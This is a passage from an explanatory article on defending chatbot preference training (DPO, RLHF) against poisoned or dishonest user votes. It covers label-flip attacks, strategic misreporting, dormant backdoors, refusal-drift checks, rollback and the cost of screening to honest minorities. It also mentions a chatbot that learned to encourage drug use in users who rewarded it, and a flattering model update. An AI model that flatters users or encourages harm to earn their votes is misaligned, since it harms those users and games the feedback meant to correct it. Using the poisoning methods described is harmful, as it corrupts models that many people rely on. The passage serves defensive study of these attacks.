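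Trolls' errors are not random, which is a serious problem for this method. Suppose trolls cast few of a platform's votes but 60% of the votes comparing a coded insult with a harmless reply. Ordinary DPO trains the model to prefer the harmless reply 40% of the time. The robust formula changes that to (0.4 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is 33% if the operator has set ε to 20%. It treats the honest minority's votes as the errors, so the model favours the insult slightly more than it would under ordinary DPO.

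### When attackers choose which votes to reverse

A stronger guarantee has to hold whichever votes the attacker reverses. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker can corrupt any fraction ε of the comparisons, by changing either the preference or the description of the options. Its method finds a set of reward models that could be correct given the data, then looks for behaviour that scores well even under the least favourable of them. This pessimism keeps the system from relying on a high score that a few false votes could have produced. The guarantee is weaker when the data covers the possible options less thoroughly, so it should be least useful on obscure subjects with few votes.

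*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) presents a defence for DPO. It studies a simplified generator in which a list of numbers, called features, describes each reply. In this model, reversing a vote between two replies changes the training update by an amount that depends only on how far apart their features are. The operator can therefore calculate which votes would do the most damage if they were false, without knowing whether they are.

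The operator sets *K*, the largest number of votes it assumes an attacker could have reversed. A method called Trim-K deletes the *K* comparisons with the greatest potential effect, and Soft-Trim-K gives them less weight instead. Yang and colleagues proved limits on how far any attack with up to *K* reversals can move the model. The guarantee no longer holds if *K* is too low, but setting it too high discards or underweights honest votes unnecessarily.

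Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K were tested on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the preferences reversed. The tests measured how far the resulting model differed from one trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker reversed the comparisons with the greatest potential effect, the difference was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 with Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 with Trim-K.

That test was close to ideal for Trim-K. The attacker had reversed the 48,000 comparisons with the greatest potential effect, and the defence deleted the same 48,000, so no false votes remained. The difference of 0.018 came from training on less data.

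A more realistic attacker chose which preferences to reverse in order to push the model toward a particular goal. Against this attack, Yang and colleagues also penalised the model for moving far from its starting point. With the penalty alone, the difference was 0.1296, and adding Trim-K reduced it by only about 9%, to 0.1176. On three datasets, the defended versions with the penalty did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker controlled 20% to 30% of the votes. With fewer false votes, the defence could do more harm than the attack.

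Most platforms will have far fewer false votes than that, so deleting comparisons from the whole dataset makes little sense for them. Deletion may suit a narrow subject where an operator already suspects an attack. The main experiments used a model with 384 features, and Yang and colleagues have only preliminary results for more complicated models. It is therefore unclear how well the method works on a full language model.

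### Rules that make lying pointless

Some people exaggerate their votes to make the chatbot suit them better, not to cause harm. A rule for combining votes is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like more by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods are not strategyproof.

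One example involves two people and two qualities, such as humour and politeness. The first person cares only about humour and the second only about politeness. Reply A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while reply B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on politeness. A gives the two people a combined benefit of 1 and B gives 0.75, so the system chooses A if both answer honestly. If the first person instead pretends to dislike politeness as much as the second likes it, their stated views on politeness cancel out and the system chooses B. The first person's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

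With more people, the damage can be much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, one strategic person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that any method offering complete protection (a fully strategyproof method) can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit when there are *k* people. The proof relies on a classic theorem about elections, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either obey one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

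One proposed defence is a compromise based on the median. The system estimates how much each person values each quality, takes the median for each quality, and allows for uncertainty by planning for the worst plausible values. If nine people rate insults at −1 and a troll rates them at +100, the average is 9.1, and a system that used it would produce insults. The median stays at −1 however much the troll exaggerates.

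The most that a person can gain by lying under this rule shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of qualities and *n* is the number of comparisons that each person makes. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The loss compared with the best result is at most about

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

apart from constants and logarithms. The second term grows with the number of people unless each of them also answers more questions. If *k* doubles, *n* has to quadruple to keep that term the same. This could suit a panel of paid raters who each judge thousands of replies, but not millions of users who each vote once or twice. The proof also requires that every combination of qualities be achievable, so that making a reply funnier never forces it to be less polite.

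The median rule has two further limits on a social platform. It counts accounts rather than people, so a troll with 11 fake accounts outvotes ten honest users. And a strategyproof rule only removes the reason to lie about what one wants, so if someone sincerely wants the chatbot to insult people, the rule counts that preference like any other.

### Tests, delays and rollback

Some false votes may still affect the model, so the operator has to check each new version before releasing it. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes a defence that keeps a fixed record of how the released model responds to a set of harmful requests and how likely it is to produce each refusal. During later training, the defence measures whether an update makes those refusals less likely. It requires a list of harmful requests but no separate model known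 to be clean.

One defence is to compare each update with the original release instead of the previous one, which matters a great deal when updates are frequent. Suppose a company releases a version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, and accepts any version that is no more than 1% less likely to refuse than the one before. After a week and about 34 releases, the model could be only 71% as likely to refuse as the original, although every version passed the test. Comparing it with the original would reveal the change.

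The reference also preserves the original model's mistakes. If that model wrongly refused harmless questions about drugs, learning to answer them could look like damage. The defence identifies refusals by keywords, so it could miss a polite refusal in unusual words. It can only detect changes on requests like those in its list, so a list of harmful requests would probably have missed the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update.

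Operators who wait before training on votes have time to investigate the accounts that cast them. On Digg, many suspicious voters had registered on the day a story appeared, which is easier to see after a week than in the first hour. The delay also makes it harder for attackers to tell which of their votes worked. But a patient attacker can prepare accounts months in advance, and honest users have to wait longer for improvements.

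If a bad version gets through, the operator can restore an earlier one, provided it has kept the weights. To find the last good version, the operator can test one from the middle of the period, then repeat this with whichever half contains the change. Six tests are enough to search 34 releases this way. The search works only if the fault stays in the model once it appears and the test detects it reliably, which may not be true of a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

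Rolling a model back to an earlier version also removes everything it learned from honest users after that version. The operator can train on those users' votes again but must first remove the hostile votes, or the same fault will return. The operator therefore needs a record of which votes were used to train each version.

An output filter is a last check, and users' votes should not be able to retrain it. If the same feedback trains the generator and the filter, a successful attack can make the generator produce more coded insults while teaching the filter to allow them. But a filter that never changes will miss new code words that trolls invent. The safest compromise is probably to let users report outputs for review, and to update the filter only with examples that trusted people have checked.

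### The cost to honest minorities

Most defences that examine votes look for disagreement with a model, a panel of raters or other users. Honest people with unusual opinions disagree too, and several of these methods can remove their influence completely.

Suppose 20% of users honestly prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one, and no one is trolling. If the operator uses the robust DPO formula with ε set to 20%, the model learns that 100% of users prefer the gentle reply, because the formula treats every minority vote as an error: (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 1. Min and colleagues' strictest filter would have the same effect, since it discards every vote against a favourite with more than a 70% chance of winning. Taking the median can also erase a minority's preference. If 30% of users care intensely about a quality and the rest are indifferent, the median importance of that quality is zero.

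When hostile votes are rare, most of the votes removed by a fairly accurate screen can be honest. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 votes are hostile, and a screen catches 80% of those but also discards 5% of the honest ones. It removes 800 hostile votes and 4,950 honest ones. If all the discarded honest votes came from a minority that cast 10% of the honest total, that group would lose half its votes.

Using a language model to judge votes may add another bias. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares replies produced with and without user feedback. A judge model that could spot a deliberately damaged reply still tended to choose the replies produced without feedback. If users know something about their own needs that the judge cannot detect, keeping only the votes that match the judge's choices discards the most useful ones.

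Operators can reduce the harm to honest users with unusual opinions by judging accounts on how they behave instead of what they like. Hundreds of accounts that register on the same day and vote within the same minute are suspicious whatever their opinions. Giving doubtful votes less weight, as Soft-Trim-K does, is also less harmful than deleting them, and people can review a sample of the discarded votes to see whose opinions are being lost. None of these methods can distinguish a careful troll from an honest eccentric who votes the same way, because their records may be identical.

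Personalisation avoids part of the problem. An operator can let a user's votes change that user's own replies immediately, but require much stronger evidence before changing the model for everyone. People with uncommon tastes then get what they want without outvoting anyone, and a troll mostly spoils their own conversations. Personalised replies still need a fixed safety limit, since Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to encourage drug use in the users who rewarded it for doing so.
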